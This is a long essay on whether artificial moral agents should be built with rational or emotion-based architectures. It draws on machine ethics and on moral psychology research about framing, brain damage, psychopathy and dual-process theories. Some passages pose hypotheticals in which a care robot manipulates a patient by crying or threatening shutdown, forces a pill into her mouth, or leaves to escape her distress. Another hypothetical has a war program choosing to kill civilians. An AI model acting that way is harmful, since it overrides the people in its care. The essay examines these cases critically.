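# Reason and Emotion in the Design of Artificial Moral Agents

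## Rational and emotion-based designs: what is being compared

Artificial moral agents are programs and robots that use moral considerations when choosing what to do. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies them, disagree about whether such agents should have anything like emotions. Some designers want moral decisions to come from explicit reasoning alone, because emotion makes human moral judgement inconsistent. Others build in internal states that serve some of the functions of guilt, fear or compassion. They think a machine without such states will misjudge moral situations, or that people will not accept it.

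Wilson's *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks* describes Patty, who must take her medicine on a strict schedule, and SAM, the home robot that reminds her. One day Patty is distressed and refuses her medicine. SAM could play on her attachment to it by crying or by threatening to shut itself down until she swallows the pill. It could put the pill in her mouth, which might amount to battery if she resists. It could reason with her. It could also ask about her worries and listen, which probably won't get her to take the pill on time but may build trust for later.

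Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson built a robot with a rational design for nearly this situation and described it in *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American. The robot keeps track of three duties: securing the benefit of the medicine, preventing the harm of a missed dose, and respecting the choice of a competent adult. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. The robot at first accepts the refusal, reminds the patient again as the hours pass, and notifies the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. Patty's distress would make no difference, because none of the inputs the Andersons list represents it.

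A designer could add her distress as an input. SAM would then detect it from her face or voice and treat it as one more fact, while remaining as unemotional as before. Wilson's plan goes further and gives SAM a level of empathy, which changes the value it assigns to each outcome, so it may come to rate listening above arguing. A fixed prohibition rules out the crying and the threats. A language model in SAM's place would have no duty or empathy variable written into it. It would process the refusal as text and respond using patterns in human writing, which includes a great deal about how people comfort, nag and shame one another.

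The ethicist Wendell Wallach (2007) recounts in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* that Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser coined the term "artificial moral agent" in 2000. Wallach uses "operational morality" for systems whose designers foresaw every situation the system would meet and settled the moral questions in advance. A pill dispenser that locks after one dose is an example, and it doesn't count as an artificial moral agent. Functional morality begins where designers can no longer foresee every choice and the system has to assess the situation itself. Calling SAM a moral agent in this sense does not imply that it is conscious or that anyone could sensibly blame it.

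### Four senses of machine emotion

People use the word "emotion" for four different things in machines. A robot can display emotion, as SAM did when it cried on cue, though only by playing a sound file. It can recognise emotion in others. It can have a functional emotion, which is an internal state that affects its behaviour as an emotion affects a human's, whether or not the machine feels anything. Finally, it might conceivably feel emotion.

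Any of these can occur without the others. *Artificial Emotion*, a survey by Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), cites work on iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, in which a falling battery level makes the robot move less and more cautiously. The programmers did not define a state called anxiety, and the robot need not look anxious. Its state concerns only its own power supply, whereas moral emotions, such as guilt, compassion or indignation, concern the interests of others or a norm. To produce a moral emotion, a designer normally adds a step called appraisal, which evaluates each event against the agent's goals and norms and sets the emotional state accordingly. For example, Patty's refusal might raise SAM's concern because it conflicts with the goal of keeping her well. If SAM had nagged her to tears the day before, a norm against badgering patients might raise its guilt.

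Empathy divides similarly into cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, and affective empathy, which is having one's own state changed by what they feel. A robot that registers Patty's distress only as a fact has at most cognitive empathy.

Li and colleagues also graded engineers' progress on their own rubric. They rated generating output to match an emotion label as mature. They rated internal states tied to the stakes of a task, like iCub's caution, as early, meaning prototypes from single laboratories that have not been independently replicated or tested in other domains. They found no system that truthfully reports its own emotional state to an outside auditor. They define artificial emotion as the integration of emotion states into a machine's representations and decisions, and make no claim about feeling.

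The argument about architecture concerns internal states, but a visitor to Patty's flat sees only what the robot displays. An experiment can therefore find that people like an "emotional" robot even when it has no internal emotional state.

### What "rational" leaves open

The meaning of "rational" also varies. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) compares its use in four disciplines. In AI, a rational agent acts to achieve the best expected outcome. Economists nearly equate rationality with consistent preferences. Philosophers ask whether beliefs and actions have good reasons behind them, and psychologists still disagree about whether people are irrational when they break the rules of logic and probability.

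In the AI sense, the agent lists the possible outcomes o of each available act a, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability given the act, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

It then picks the act with the highest total, the expected utility. Few real agents can do this for every choice, so designers often settle for an option that is good enough, or for the best one the available computing power can find. The procedure does not determine U, the values. If SAM's U counts only swallowed pills, a correct calculation may well favor forcing the patient to take them. The same is true of robots that follow principles. One could reason flawlessly from "never override a patient" and another from "never leave a dose untaken", and deduction would not settle which principle to install.

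"Rational" here means coherently pursuing given ends or faithfully following given principles, which someone still has to choose. The Andersons had a learning program extract the robot's principle from cases in which people had already determined the right decision, so the robot inherits whatever was right or wrong in those people's judgement.

The term "rational architecture" therefore describes how a machine is built and does not imply that the design is better. It covers designs in which rules, duties or calculated outcomes determine the choice and no emotional state enters the computation. An emotion-based architecture, in which such a state changes how the machine finds, weighs or excludes options, can be just as rational in the sense given above. Wilson's SAM, for example, multiplies some of its values by an empathy factor and then picks the option with the highest total, as any other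 maximiser does.

Psychologists have also struggled with this contrast in people. In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) notes that even the chief proponents of dividing moral thought into "emotional" and "rational" processes recognise the division's shortcomings. He instead uses a distinction from the study of learning algorithms. A mind can work out the value of an act from a model of what the act will cause, or it can attach value to the act directly because of past experience with acts of that kind. An engineer could use the second method to train a robot to avoid forcing pills on anyone. The robot's avoidance would resemble a gut aversion, even though no one had modelled an emotion.

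### Three kinds of consistency, and correctness

The main appeal of a rational architecture is consistency. The term refers to three separate properties, and a machine can have all three and still be wrong.

- *Repeatability* is giving the same answer when the identical case comes up again. Give SAM the record of Patty's refusal twice: if it alerts the doctor once and lets the matter drop the other time, it fails.
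- *Invariance* is giving the same answer when only morally irrelevant features change, such as wording or order. If SAM alerts the doctor at "I won't take it" and lets the matter drop at "I'm not taking it", it fails, however repeatable each answer is.
- *Coherence* is holding judgements or preferences that do not contradict one another. If SAM ranks reminding above waiting, waiting above alerting the doctor, and alerting the doctor above reminding, it fails, because whatever it does, it ranks something else higher.
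- *Correctness* is giving the morally right answer by a stated standard. A SAM that forces the pill on every competent adult who refuses can pass the tests above; by the standard of patient autonomy it is wrong every time.

The reverse also happens. A robot that tosses a coin will sometimes do the right thing.

Emotional states make repeatability harder to judge. If Monday's quarrel leaves SAM more cautious on Tuesday, it may respond differently to the same words from Patty. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the quarrel counts as part of the case. Invariance is a deeper problem, because testing for it requires first deciding which features are morally irrelevant, such as whether Patty's tears matter. They can change the decision in Wilson's design, but the Andersons' robot has no input for them.

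### Moral theories and the trolley cases

Moral theories differ on how to decide what to do. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Deontologists hold that we have duties to do some acts and avoid others, even when breaking those duties would produce more total well-being. Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what an honest, kind or courageous person would do.

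The Andersons' three duties are "prima facie" duties, meaning that each binds unless another outweighs it in the case at hand. The Andersons chose this approach over plain utilitarian arithmetic, and in Scientific American they gave the usual objection that such arithmetic has trouble with justice and can sacrifice an individual to the interests of the majority. They also took the arithmetic as evidence that a plausible ethical theory is computable in principle. Virtue ethics poses a problem for a designer who wants no emotion, because Aristotle counted feeling the right things, at the right time and to the right degree, as part of virtue itself. By his standard, an agent that does all the right things but feels nothing lacks part of virtue.

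Philosophers and psychologists probe these differences with sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several. In Philippa Foot's trolley case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and the driver can steer it onto a branch where it will kill one. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) opens with this case. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet many people who would steer the trolley would refuse to push the man.

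A utilitarian who considers only the deaths sees the two cases as equivalent, and so thinks a person who would steer the trolley but not push the man fails a test of invariance. Others reply that the cases differ because the lone worker's death is a side effect of turning the trolley, and the plan would work just as well if he weren't there, whereas the plan on the bridge uses the man's body as the means of stopping the trolley. According to the principle of double effect, harming someone as a means is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect. Wilson includes this principle in SAM's arithmetic as a multiplier that enlarges the value, good or bad, of anything that serves as a means to the goal. A machine without emotions can therefore refuse to push the man if its designer thinks the distinction matters.

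### The dispute over emotion

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason discovers facts and finds means to ends, but cannot by itself supply an end or move anyone to act. He thought moral approval and disapproval come from sentiment. Immanuel Kant thought that reason alone could supply ends and move people to act, and that the moral law binds every rational being whatever it feels. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagined a man whose own grief has extinguished all his sympathy but who still helps others from duty, and held that only then does the man's help have genuine moral worth.

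The contrast between rational and emotional machines does not quite match the one between Kant and Hume. Kant's grieving man has inclinations and a will that can overcome them, while the Andersons' robot has neither. A designer can also write human sentiments into U and leave the reasoning to the machine, which looks rather like the division of labour Hume described.

Wallach and Colin Allen, who co-wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), make the best-known case for going beyond reasoning. They use the term "supra-rational faculties" for capacities other than reasoning on which moral judgement may depend. Wallach lists emotions, a body situated among other people and things, social skills, consciousness, an understanding of meaning, and a theory of mind, which is the ability to recognise that others have beliefs and intentions of their own. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision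 Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen write that even utilitarian or duty-based agents may need such faculties. They observe that an agent applying any of these theories needs to know about human psychology and the effects of its actions, and has to estimate whether it has enough information to begin with.

Allen argued in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that no agent, even with perfect information, could compute all the consequences of an act before acting, so moral agents must have dispositions to react acceptably. Pride, regret or shame can strengthen or weaken those dispositions. This is a good argument for fast dispositions but a weaker one for emotions, because Allen adds that a reasoned resolve can adjust the dispositions too. In a talk, Wallach (2007) raised the possibility that our constant likes and dislikes set the limits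 of what we think worth considering at all. If so, a machine without them might reason well but fail to consider the right things.

Neither man claims that every moral machine needs emotions of its own. Wallach expects financial systems to calculate net welfare without emotional intelligence, but he expects home-care robots to need at least the ability to read the emotions of the people around them. He also presents the opposing case, that computers free of emotion, desire and prejudice might be the perfect moral reasoners. They could examine far more options than people, who cut deliberation short with rules of thumb and gut feeling. However, he thought humans were still better at framing a problem and working with incomplete information.

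The Andersons make that opposing case in Scientific American. They think people get carried away by emotion and favour themselves and those close to them, while a machine could be impartial and still include human emotions in its calculations. This view leads easily to the objection that artificial emotion would make an otherwise rational machine as irrational as humans can be. Li and colleagues report this objection, along with a more specific worry that a machine with negative emotional states might relieve them at the expense of its task. For example, a SAM that found Patty's distress unpleasant could leave the room.

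One reply, which Li and colleagues take from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that autonomous agents will have emotions anyway, because the signals they use to rate their own condition and anticipate outcomes already do what emotions do. This reply defines emotion so broadly that the Andersons' running score for harm might count as one, and there would be no rational architectures left to compare. Li and colleagues' own reply is more useful to a designer. They concede that emotional components may reduce objectivity and efficiency in narrow tasks. For highly autonomous systems, they would allow mild states, such as something like empathy that suppresses harmful behaviour, and would add a supervisory mechanism that shuts down the emotional module when its responses exceed set safety limits. They mark that mechanism as absent in their table of what engineers have built.

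## How emotion helps and distorts human moral judgement

Arguments for and against building emotion into machines rest on claims about how emotion affects human moral judgement. Psychologists have tested these claims by giving people moral dilemmas, exposing them to foul smells, and studying convicted offenders and patients with brain damage.

### Framing, order and omission

Suppose a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Programme A would save 200 of them. Programme B offers a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. The same choice can also be described in terms of deaths. Under A, 600 people will die, and under B there is a one-in-four chance that nobody dies and a three-in-four chance that everyone does. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced puzzles of this type in 1981. Most people choose the sure option when they read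 about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave such puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the first puzzle they saw described deaths, but only 32% did when it described lives saved. Among the others, the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers did no better than the other group on the test of invariance.

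The same people rated trolley cases on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Everyone saw the switch case. Half also saw a case in which someone pushes a hiker into the path of a runaway boxcar, and the other half saw one in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into its path. The switch case got an average rating of 3.2 from people who saw it first and 4.2 from those who saw it second. People were also more likely to rate pushing and switching as equally bad when the push came first (45%) than when the switch came first (24%).

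Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate these effects of wording and order. They told half the respondents to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Those respondents took nearly twice as long as the others, or longer, but wording and order swayed them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the puzzles, or who said they already had stable opinions about them, did no better. The result surprised both researchers. Their earlier paper, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012), reported similar order effects, and *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that later studies have confirmed them.

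Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), Spranca, Minsk and Baron described a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill and knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. Many people thought it worse to recommend the dressing.

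A utilitarian would call it an error to judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful omission. Many deontologists would not, since they think doing harm is worse than allowing it. But they too would struggle to defend judgements that change with the order in which cases are presented. A 2012 study found this effect when people judged acts and omissions, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own.

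Trolley cases tend to make omission bias hard to detect, because someone who refuses to push the man may be following a norm against killing or may simply prefer not to act. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews the CNI model, which separates these explanations by estimating a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and general preference for inaction. Researchers write several versions of each dilemma. A norm forbids the action in some versions and requires it in others. The action does more good than harm in half of them. A person who declines to act in every version prefers inaction, whatever principle they cite.

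### How much of the error is emotional

Unlike those experiments, others did change people's emotions, and their early results were striking. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser describe several in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006) found that people in a happy mood were more willing to let someone be used as a means to a greater good. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) used hypnosis to link a neutral word with disgust, and people then condemned moral violations more severely.

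The evidence that disgust makes moral judgements harsher has not held up well. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies in which experimenters induced disgust before or during a moral judgement task. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect that was strongest when experimenters used tastes or smells. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, Landy and Goodwin estimated the effect at −0.01. They also think common flaws in the experiments make 0.11 an upper bound.

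This was incidental disgust, meaning its source was unrelated to the case. A bad smell in the laboratory may barely affect moral judgement even if horror at the thought of pushing a man to his death affects it greatly. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley study, people rated pushing the victim 0.48 standard deviations worse than dropping him with a lever, although both acts kill one person as a means of saving five. Physical contact matters to people, plausibly because of an emotional reaction.

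Framing effects do not need emotion. Tversky and Kahneman explained them with prospect theory, according to which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for slightly less than the one before. In 1992 they estimated from choices about money that the value of a gain grows roughly as its size raised to the power 0.88. Losses follow the same curve, multiplied by a negative constant, −k. Applied to the 800 lives, and leaving out the theory's separate adjustment of probabilities, the formula gives:

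Lives saved: A = 200^0.88 ≈ 106; B = ¼ × 800^0.88 ≈ 90

Deaths: A = −k × 600^0.88 ≈ −278k; B = −k × ¾ × 800^0.88 ≈ −269k

The formula gives the sure option the higher value under the first description and the gamble the higher value under the second. A program with no emotional state could run this formula and switch its answer just as people do. People may also dread deaths, but the switch doesn't depend on that dread.

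David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case they are not making an error here. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the same wording should have the same effect in the second puzzle a person sees, but preferences there moved towards an even split. They also think experts would know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

People's verdicts seem to depend on the order of the cases because people are trying to be coherent. Someone who has just condemned the push notices that the switch case resembles it, and judges the switch more harshly to match. Emotion may well explain the first verdict, but a wish to treat similar cases alike would explain why that verdict affects the second.

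### Damasio's somatic markers

The best-known argument that emotion improves decisions comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still had a high IQ and could describe sensible ways of handling social problems, but he made a series of bad decisions that ruined his working life and his marriage, and he talked about them with little feeling. Damasio suspected that this lack of feeling was part of the cause of his bad decisions.

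His somatic marker hypothesis works like this:

1. A person makes a choice, it turns out well or badly, and the body reacts, for example with a racing heart or a tight stomach.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
3. When the person later considers a similar option, the region reactivates the state, either in the body itself or only in the parts of the brain that represent the body.
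4. The reactivated state, the "somatic marker", works as an alarm or an incentive. The person may feel it consciously, or it may bias the choice without any awareness.
5. The person rejects some options at once and reasons about the few that remain.

In this account, people still reason, but emotion narrows the options so that they can finish in time, much as Allen's ready-made dispositions would do for a machine.

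Damasio and his colleagues tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Two decks pay large wins but even larger losses, and two pay small wins and smaller losses. Healthy players gradually moved to the safer decks, and their palms began to sweat before they reached for a risky one. Patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat beforehand and kept choosing the risky decks, in some cases after they had worked out which decks were bad. Damasio's group believed that bodily signals had guided the healthy players before they knew why they were choosing the safer decks. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they began to favor them. The finding that the patients chose poorly still stands, but the game gives weaker evidence that bodily signals come before knowledge.

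### Moral dilemmas after prefrontal damage

Koenigs, Young, Damasio and colleagues (2007) brought this approach to moral judgement in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They compared six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides with twelve patients who had brain damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. The six had generally intact intelligence and normal mood, but their skin did not respond normally to emotionally charged pictures. A clinician rated their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt as severely impaired in five cases and somewhat less impaired in the sixth.

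Everyone answered questions about 50 hypothetical scenarios. Eighteen had no moral content, 11 were "impersonal" moral dilemmas such as the switch case, and 21 were "personal" ones such as the footbridge case, in which the action tends to arouse strong emotion. The three groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral or impersonal scenarios. On the personal ones, the six patients' odds of endorsing the harmful action were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other patients.

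The extra endorsements came from only some of the personal scenarios. In eight of them, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, healthy people almost unanimously rejected the act, and so did all six patients. The other 13 set a disturbing act against a large benefit to others, such as smothering one's own baby to save several people. For these scenarios, the odds ratios were 4.7 and 5.4, and the patients endorsed the act more often than either comparison group in all 13.

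Koenigs and colleagues reason that the patients still know the explicit norms against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible. When the two norms agree, the patients answer like everyone else. When they conflict, most people are swayed by an aversion to the harm that the patients do not feel. The experiment is small, and some of the differences only just reached statistical significance. Still, it is better evidence of cause than a brain scan, which cannot show whether an emotion produced a judgement or followed from it.

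Other evidence is consistent with this. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to such dilemmas are less likely to endorse the harm, and that patients with ventromedial damage endorse it without that response. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and for imagining scenes. Unlike the ventromedial patients, they were more emotionally aroused than controls and approved of the utilitarian options less often.

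Ventromedial damage impairs people's judgement rather than turning them into unemotional calculators. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that the patients also base their moral judgements mainly on outcomes and neglect intentions, so they misjudge attempted and accidental harms. They also do badly in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A player who only wanted money would accept any offer above zero, but the patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger.

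*The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes from this contrast that a simple explanation based on altered emotional responsiveness is inadequate. It also points out that the game involves real money, while nobody knows what the patients would do on a real footbridge. Scientists disagree about what the damaged region does. Shenhav and Greene think it combines emotional reactions with other considerations to form an overall judgement, whereas Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, argue that it helps to regulate emotion. If Hu and Jiang are right, the patients have lost some control over their emotions as well as some of the emotions themselves.

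### Psychopathy and moral knowledge

Psychopathy seems to offer a second test. Psychologists describe psychopathic people as callous, deceitful and impulsive, with little guilt or empathy. If moral understanding depends on emotion, psychopathic people should have trouble telling right from wrong.

An influential test of emotion's role in moral judgement uses the difference between moral and conventional rules. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it. *Psychopaths and blame* describes how James Blair gave psychopathic offenders a similar task and found that they did not reliably draw this distinction. Surprisingly, they tended to deny that authority could make any of the transgressions acceptable. Some researchers proposed that the offenders lacked empathy and so did not see a victim's suffering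 as a special reason against an act. But Blair's sample was small, and prisoners who want to make a good impression have a motive to condemn everything.

*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) reports a version of the task that makes such posturing harder by forcing participants to choose between the two kinds of wrong. Among 109 incarcerated offenders, those with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than those with lower scores. IQ and some individual components of psychopathy helped to explain performance. The researchers concluded only that the data were insufficient to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

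Cima and colleagues make the stronger claim that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care. They gave 21 of the dilemmas that Koenigs and colleagues had used to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. All three groups endorsed personal harms less often than impersonal ones, and the groups did not differ significantly. In a separate stress test, the psychopathic offenders, unlike the others, had shown no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol, so their emotional responses did seem flat. But 14 people is a small group from which to infer that no difference exists. In four of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, the psychopathic offenders endorsed the harm more often than the other groups by 20 to 40 percentage points.

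Larger samples do show a slight difference. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to sacrificial dilemmas and 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for about 3% of the variation in answers and 1% of the variation in reasoning.

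Part of the disagreement may come from the questions asked. Koenigs and colleagues and Cima and colleagues both asked *Would you push him?* rather than *Is it acceptable to push him?* *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports an experiment that asked 102 students both questions. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially the emotional ones, were more likely to say they would do the harmful act, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The research reviewed in *Beyond Trolleyology* is more mixed. In one study of American online workers, psychopathy seemed to be associated with differences both in people's own standards and in their understanding of what society considers wrong.

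Psychopathy is also a poor stand-in for the absence of emotion. *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?* (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 studies of people assessed with the standard checklist and found that 89% of 1,672 reported effects on empathy and emotion recognition were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that no difference exists, because small studies often miss real ones, but the larger studies had an even higher share of null results. Brain scans give similar results. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) found that 85% of 1,573 tests linking psychopathy to the middle of the frontal lobes, including the region damaged in Koenigs's patients, were null. The paper adds that patients with damage there rarely have the full set of psychopathic traits.

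Some components of psychopathy may cancel each other out. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that offenders' total scores had no meaningful relation to their moral decisions, while separate components were related to those decisions in different directions. The link between psychopathy and bad conduct is also partly built in, because the checklist counts antisocial behaviour towards the score. The safest conclusion is that many people who behave very badly can still say what is wrong.

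### Greene, Haidt and the rationalists

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory explains much of the dilemma evidence. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains and found more activity in areas linked to emotion during personal dilemmas than impersonal ones. According to the theory, the thought of pushing a man off the footbridge triggers a fast, automatic emotional response, which usually overrides a slower, more effortful process that counts the lives. The thought of flipping the switch triggers very little of this response, so the slower process prevails. According to Marshall and colleagues, Greene later argued that most people's disapproval of the push is irrational because it ignores consequences.

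That last step depends on accepting that consequences are what matter. Standard dilemmas also don't distinguish people who approve of the push out of deep concern for the five workers from people who approve because harming the one doesn't bother them. The weak correlation between psychopathy and utilitarian answers suggests that indifference accounts for some of those answers. A reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues (2009) also weakened Greene's timing evidence. People had seemed slower to approve of personal harms than to reject them, but much of the difference came from a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected an appalling act.

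Jonathan Haidt gives reasoning an even smaller role. In the social intuitionist model, which he set out in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), a situation triggers an intuition, a sudden sense that something is good or bad. The judgement follows directly from this intuition, and reasoning usually comes afterwards, when people have to justify themselves. Their arguments, or just their approval or disapproval, then trigger intuitions in others. A person can reason privately to a different judgement, but Haidt thinks this is rare.

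Haidt's most famous evidence comes from people's responses to a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many people condemned the siblings and continued to do so after an interviewer rebutted every reason they gave. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found some evidence that philosophers choose principles to fit their verdicts. Philosophers who had read about the lever were more likely than those who had read about the push to say that harming someone face to face is morally *better* than harming them impersonally (32% to 22%). Academics from other fields showed no detectable shift, so the philosophers may have been more practised at this kind of reasoning. The evidence is mixed, because the 2012 finding that the order of the cases changed philosophers' support for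 the principle of double effect did not reappear in the later study.

Rationalists reply that Haidt's subjects had better reasons than he allowed. *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that many people did not believe the story's assurances that the sex would do no harm. Someone who doubts those assurances has an ordinary reason to object, even if the interviewer won't accept it. This weakens dumbfounding as evidence against rationalism, although people may have disapproved first and doubted the assurances afterwards.

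In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May argues more broadly that people reach moral judgements by inference, often fast and unconscious, about things such as who caused a harm and whether they intended it. Emotions may direct attention or follow from the verdict, but in his view they have little influence of their own. The tiny disgust effect fits this view, as do the normal answers Koenigs's patients gave to most scenarios. The 13 hard scenarios fit it less well, because a loss of social emotion seems to have changed the patients' answers to them.

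May and Haidt disagree less than they appear to. If someone instantly and unconsciously registers that the man on the bridge is being used as a tool, May would call this reasoning and Haidt would call it intuition, but both terms leave open whether a feeling was involved.

### Consequences for machine design

A machine without emotions would escape the influence of mood and disgust, and perhaps whatever makes pushing someone to their death seem so much worse than pulling a lever that kills them. The measured effect of incidental disgust on people's moral judgements is close to zero, however. Other errors could remain without emotion. A machine would give different answers when the same outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths if its designer valued outcomes as gains and losses from a starting point. It would show omission bias if its duties gave more weight to the harm it causes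 than to the harm it allows, and it could develop order effects if it adjusted each verdict to fit the previous one. Language models might learn all of these errors from human writing without any designer choosing them.

Patients and offenders with damaged or unusual emotions often retain their moral knowledge and still act badly, so the common comparison of emotionless machines to psychopaths raises a worry more about how the machines would act than about what they would know. In people, emotion seems to help turn a moral judgement into action, but an engineer could connect the two by other means, such as a rule that blocks any act the machine classifies as wrong. Without some such connection, SAM could sort moral wrongs from conventional ones without a mistake and still force the pill into Patty's mouth.

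## Agents that decide by rules and calculated outcomes

Many designers find rational architectures attractive because the agent has no fear, anger or sympathy that could keep it from acting on its judgment.

### The case for leaving emotion out

In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (2012), Pontier and Hoorn take up the Andersons' argument for impartial machines and add that machines are still far easier to predict than people. Wallach had pointed to another possible advantage, that a computer has no base motives such as greed unless someone programs them in. He was less sure about agents evolved in simulation, since greed may be essential to evolution.

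Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) make a later version of the case for non-emotional agents in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*. They admit that people may find it off-putting to involve a machine in an emotionally difficult decision, but they think this difficulty is the reason to involve a non-emotional agent, because it can reduce human inconsistency. They would hand over only the stages of the decision where people tend to make mistakes or face more data than they can handle.

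The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), applies the argument to war. He thinks armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier may shoot before he is sure of his target, but a robot has no need to protect itself and can wait. Engineers can also build robots without emotions that cloud judgement or lead to anger and frustration. Arkin thinks robots also need not share people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, which probably contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, in his view. His other reasons have little to do with emotion: robots may have better sensors, combine information faster, and report violations by anyone in their unit.

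Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a survey that the US Army carried out in Iraq in 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. About 10% said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged Iraqi property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% of the whole group thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances, and fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour. Most important for Arkin's argument, troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

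### Restraint and the human baseline

That last figure does not show how much of the mistreatment was caused by anger. Troops who had seen heavy combat were also nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, and heavy combat presumably makes people angry. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) surveyed a brigade in Iraq and found that the frequency and intensity of combat were the best predictors of unethical conduct. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once they controlled for combat.

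Only some of the causes Arkin lists are emotional, such as revenge and frustration. Others include poor training, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. He says people also kill civilians because it is strategically useful, for profit, or to remove people who might later become fighters. He calls these ways of thinking alien to artificial intelligence. Yet a program that only maximised the chance of victory could select killing civilians as a strategy without any emotion, unless a rule prevented it.

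Emotion also restrains people. Arkin cites a study by the army historian S. L. A. Marshall in which only 15% of 400 infantrymen in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall had the data to support the figure. Arkin takes the low rate of firing as a sign that soldiers lacked an "offensive spirit", but it could also reflect a reluctance to kill. His remarks on drone operators support the second reading. He writes that distance lets people kill without regret, and thinks this will make atrocities harder to reduce. If so, a robot that cannot feel regret needs some other restraint on killing.

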